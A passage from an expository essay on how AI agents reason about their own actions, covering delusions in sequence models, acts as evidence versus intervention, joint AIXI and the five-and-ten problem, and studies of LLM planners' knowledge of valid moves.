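MuZero's transition function takes the act as an input, so choosing an act doesn't change the program's representation of the current position. A sequence model instead learns to predict the next item in a series, and if the series records what an agent did and saw, the model predicts the agent's acts too. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how such a model can go wrong when it starts to act.

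In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns these probabilities:

| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert opens box 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Expert opens box 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the probability for that box rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 0) = 1, which is correct because the expert knew where the prize was.

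Now the model has to act in the expert's place, without information about where the prize is. It samples a box from its own probabilities, for example box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have done the same for box 2. It therefore predicts a prize from either act, although one of the boxes contains a frog.

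The correction is to treat the agent's own act as an intervention, which cuts the act off from its usual causes. The prize's location influenced the expert's act, but it does not influence the agent's guess. The probability that the prize is in box 1 therefore stays at 1/2 whichever box the agent picks, and the agent's chance of winning is also 1/2.

The mistake can change what the agent does. Suppose a prize is worth 1, a frog is worth −1, and somebody offers to reveal the prize's location for 0.1. Opening a box blindly is worth 0 on average, and paying first is worth 0.9. But the deluded agent values a blind guess at 1, so it refuses the offer. If it then finds a frog, it has seen something it gave a probability of zero. To work out where the prize is, it has to divide 0 by 0, as the agent with the two bills did when it was certain that it would not take the $10. An agent that intervened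 would correctly conclude that the prize is in the other box.

Ortega and colleagues add that choosing the right calculation requires knowing what causes what. If somebody waited for the agent to choose a box and always put the prize in that one, the agent's act would determine where the prize is, and its certainty would be justified. The delusion also disappears if the agent can see the prize's location before it acts, because its choice then adds no information.

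"Shaking the Foundations: Delusions in Sequence Models for Interaction and Control" opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, but when he asks again, it repeats the mistake. The paper's explanation is that a language model can make up a sentence and then treat it as evidence, because the people who wrote such sentences in its training data usually knew what was on the menu. The paper also reports that supervised training can teach a model to treat data either as evidence or as its own action, depending on the error signals it receives.

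### When one's own act is evidence

The agent's mistake could also be described without mentioning interventions, as using a table of probabilities for the *expert's* acts to interpret its own. If the table had a separate entry for "a box that I open without knowing", the agent could treat its act as evidence and learn nothing from it, because the act would carry no information. This matters because some agents' acts do carry information about the world.

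*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents agents that use this information. Marcus Hutter co-wrote both papers. Such an agent assigns probabilities to "universes", each of which describes the whole sequence of the agent's acts and observations. When the agent acts or observes something, it gives more weight to the universes that predicted that act or observation. To evaluate an act beforehand, it adjusts the weights as if it had taken the act, then calculates the expected reward.

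For example, suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect.

- **Act as evidence.** Supposing that it cooperates rules out the universe in which both defect, so cooperating is worth 3. Supposing that it defects rules out the other universe, so defecting is worth 1. The agent cooperates.
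- **Act as intervention.** The weights stay at one half each, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and defecting is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The agent defects.

Neither player's act causes the other's in either universe. The acts are linked in the agent's beliefs because it doesn't yet know what the players' shared program will return.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that these agents act as if they were choosing which universe to live in, even when every universe they consider is deterministic. To suppose a different act, the agent considers a universe in which that act was always going to happen. It doesn't have to suppose a small miracle or a change in the value of a mathematical function. In Ahmed's bet on the past, Alice loses a dollar in every universe where she takes Bet 1, so an agent of this kind would take Bet 2.

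They give two reasons for treating acts as evidence. Doing so allows agents to cooperate where agents that treat their acts as interventions would not, and it suits current AI models, which estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. The first reason will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who thinks that defecting against a copy is rational. The second is practical, but the sequence model with the frog shows that a convenient computation may be wrong.

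The two examples are compatible because they involve different kinds of connection. The expert's act indicated where the prize was because the expert knew, and this connection breaks when somebody ignorant takes over. The copies' acts are connected because the copies have the same program, and this connection holds while they are choosing. Under certain conditions, an agent can learn which kind of connection it has. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent gives positive weight from the start to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, its predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually happens.

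### Acts the agent does not expect to take

That guarantee doesn't cover histories that never happen. An agent that treats acts as evidence also needs to give every act a probability above zero to calculate what would follow from it. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a "grain of uncertainty". It is easy to meet, because including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

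Including a random universe ensures that the calculation has an answer, but the answer may be useless. If the agent takes a certain act only in that universe, its estimate for the act comes entirely from a universe where rewards don't depend on what anyone does.

The agent that blamed cosmic rays for its better act had this kind of problem, and the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows when it arises. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it is working normally. Otherwise it has a fault that would make it grab the $10 and lose it, leaving it with nothing. What it expects from taking the $10 depends on how often it thinks it would take it when working normally:

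| Chance of taking the $10 if normal | Probability of being normal, supposing it takes the $10 | Expected value of the $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $0.10 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | $9.09 |

The agent takes the $5 in the first row, as it expected to, and the $10 in the second. Its choice switches at about 1 in 1,000, which is the probability of the fault. So a little uncertainty helps only if enough of it belongs to hypotheses in which the agent takes the act for ordinary reasons.

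Nobody seems to have proved that a universal agent escapes this. The standard model of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. It treats its acts as inputs from outside, like Alexei pressing the buttons of his video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", which predicts its own acts along with its observations. Its starting probabilities are positive for every finite sequence of acts and observations, so it never divides by zero.

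Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the environment repeats it back. Yet for some uncomputable sequence of acts, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observation does not converge to 1. They considered the worst case because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so none of its hypotheses fully describes them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

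They also have a positive result about joint AIXI, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output. If we rescale the probabilities to always add up to 1, the predictions become accurate in the long run in every deterministic environment, whatever acts the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

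Both results concern what the agent predicts after acts it has taken, however surprising those acts were, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the agent has a bad estimate for an act it never takes. The cases are similar in that joint AIXI's expectations about its own behavior can distort what it expects from the world, but there is no theorem about low-probability acts as such.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers an agent with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The agent's hypotheses can then cover its own behavior. If it read its source code, it would presumably become nearly certain of its future acts and would then have to evaluate others that it considered almost impossible. Wyeth describes what happens when learning pushes an act's probability close to zero as an open problem that has yet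 to be stated precisely.

He tried to prove that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident that it will keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumed that the agent's estimates for acts it does not take are accurate enough, but they can be too low.

An example from the same essay shows how this might happen over several steps. An agent wants to get to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. It would rather stay where it is than drown. The agent plans only one step ahead and *predicts* its later acts, so if it isn't confident that it will swim, it stays on shore and never learns whether it would have. An agent that planned the whole journey would simply choose to swim. But assuming that it will always act as planned could also cause trouble. If radiation in a disaster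 area might flip bits in a cleaning robot and make it misbehave, a robot that makes this assumption would keep going back in. Wyeth thinks some trade-off between the two approaches may be unavoidable.

Treating acts as interventions doesn't remove the problem of untested acts either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any computable policy, some "dogmatic" choice of starting probabilities makes ordinary AIXI stick to that policy, as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent may believe any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, so it never departs and never sees anything that contradicts the belief. This is closer to the five-and-ten problem than anything proved about joint AIXI, though the false belief comes from the agent's starting assumptions and not from a proof.

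Wrong beliefs about untaken acts are sometimes harmless. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by Kalai and Lehrer on repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. If each player responds as well as possible to beliefs that nothing in the actual play contradicts, the game goes exactly as it would in some equilibrium where all players have correct beliefs. This does not hold in general when agents must also learn their own payoffs. An agent can then choose $5 over $10 because it wrongly believes that taking the $10 would leave it worse off.

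*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* suggests adding exploration, as others did for the five-and-ten problem. The drawback in both cases is that some experiments can't be undone.

### Language models and valid moves

Planning puzzles are a good way to test whether a language model knows which acts are open, because the rules determine the answer. In Blocksworld, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each act has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are true afterwards. If block A is on top of block B, picking up B is invalid. A tester can therefore check a claim about a move that nobody has made, which was not possible for the robot that never tried the kitchen door.

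*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examines whether language models that have learned to plan can also distinguish valid acts from invalid ones. After the models were trained on sequences of valid acts, a linear formula applied to a model's internal activity could recover whether an act was valid, along with some facts about the state. In some cases, the internal activity distinguished valid acts from invalid ones even though the model's output probabilities did not.

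A model may contain information about which acts are open without using it when it chooses. Finding this information with a formula doesn't show that the model uses it at all. The information matters for planning only if it affects which acts the planner considers.

Models recovered the rules better when they were trained on a wider range of states, for example from random walks. This makes sense given MuZero's training. An expert's shortest plans visit few states, so a model trained only on those plans has little information about what happens outside them. Random walks include moves that a good planner would seldom make.

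Skill at one planning task is weak evidence of skill at another. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models on PDDL, a formal language for describing acts, preconditions and effects. Some models that did well on one aspect of the language, including top performers, were among the worst on another. A model that writes good plans may therefore be unreliable when asked which moves were available or what a rejected move would have done.

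*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses an interactive test. The agent can call tools that list the acts, describe each one and report the current state. It proposes one act at a time, and a single invalid act ends the attempt. In one version, a second model, the critic, reviews each act before it takes effect.

An agent in this test doesn't need to remember which acts are open, because it can look them up, much as MuZero gets the legal moves for its current position. It still has to work out which acts will be open several moves later. The agent may also declare that the goal is impossible, but as with the domino boards, failing to find a plan isn't enough to show this.
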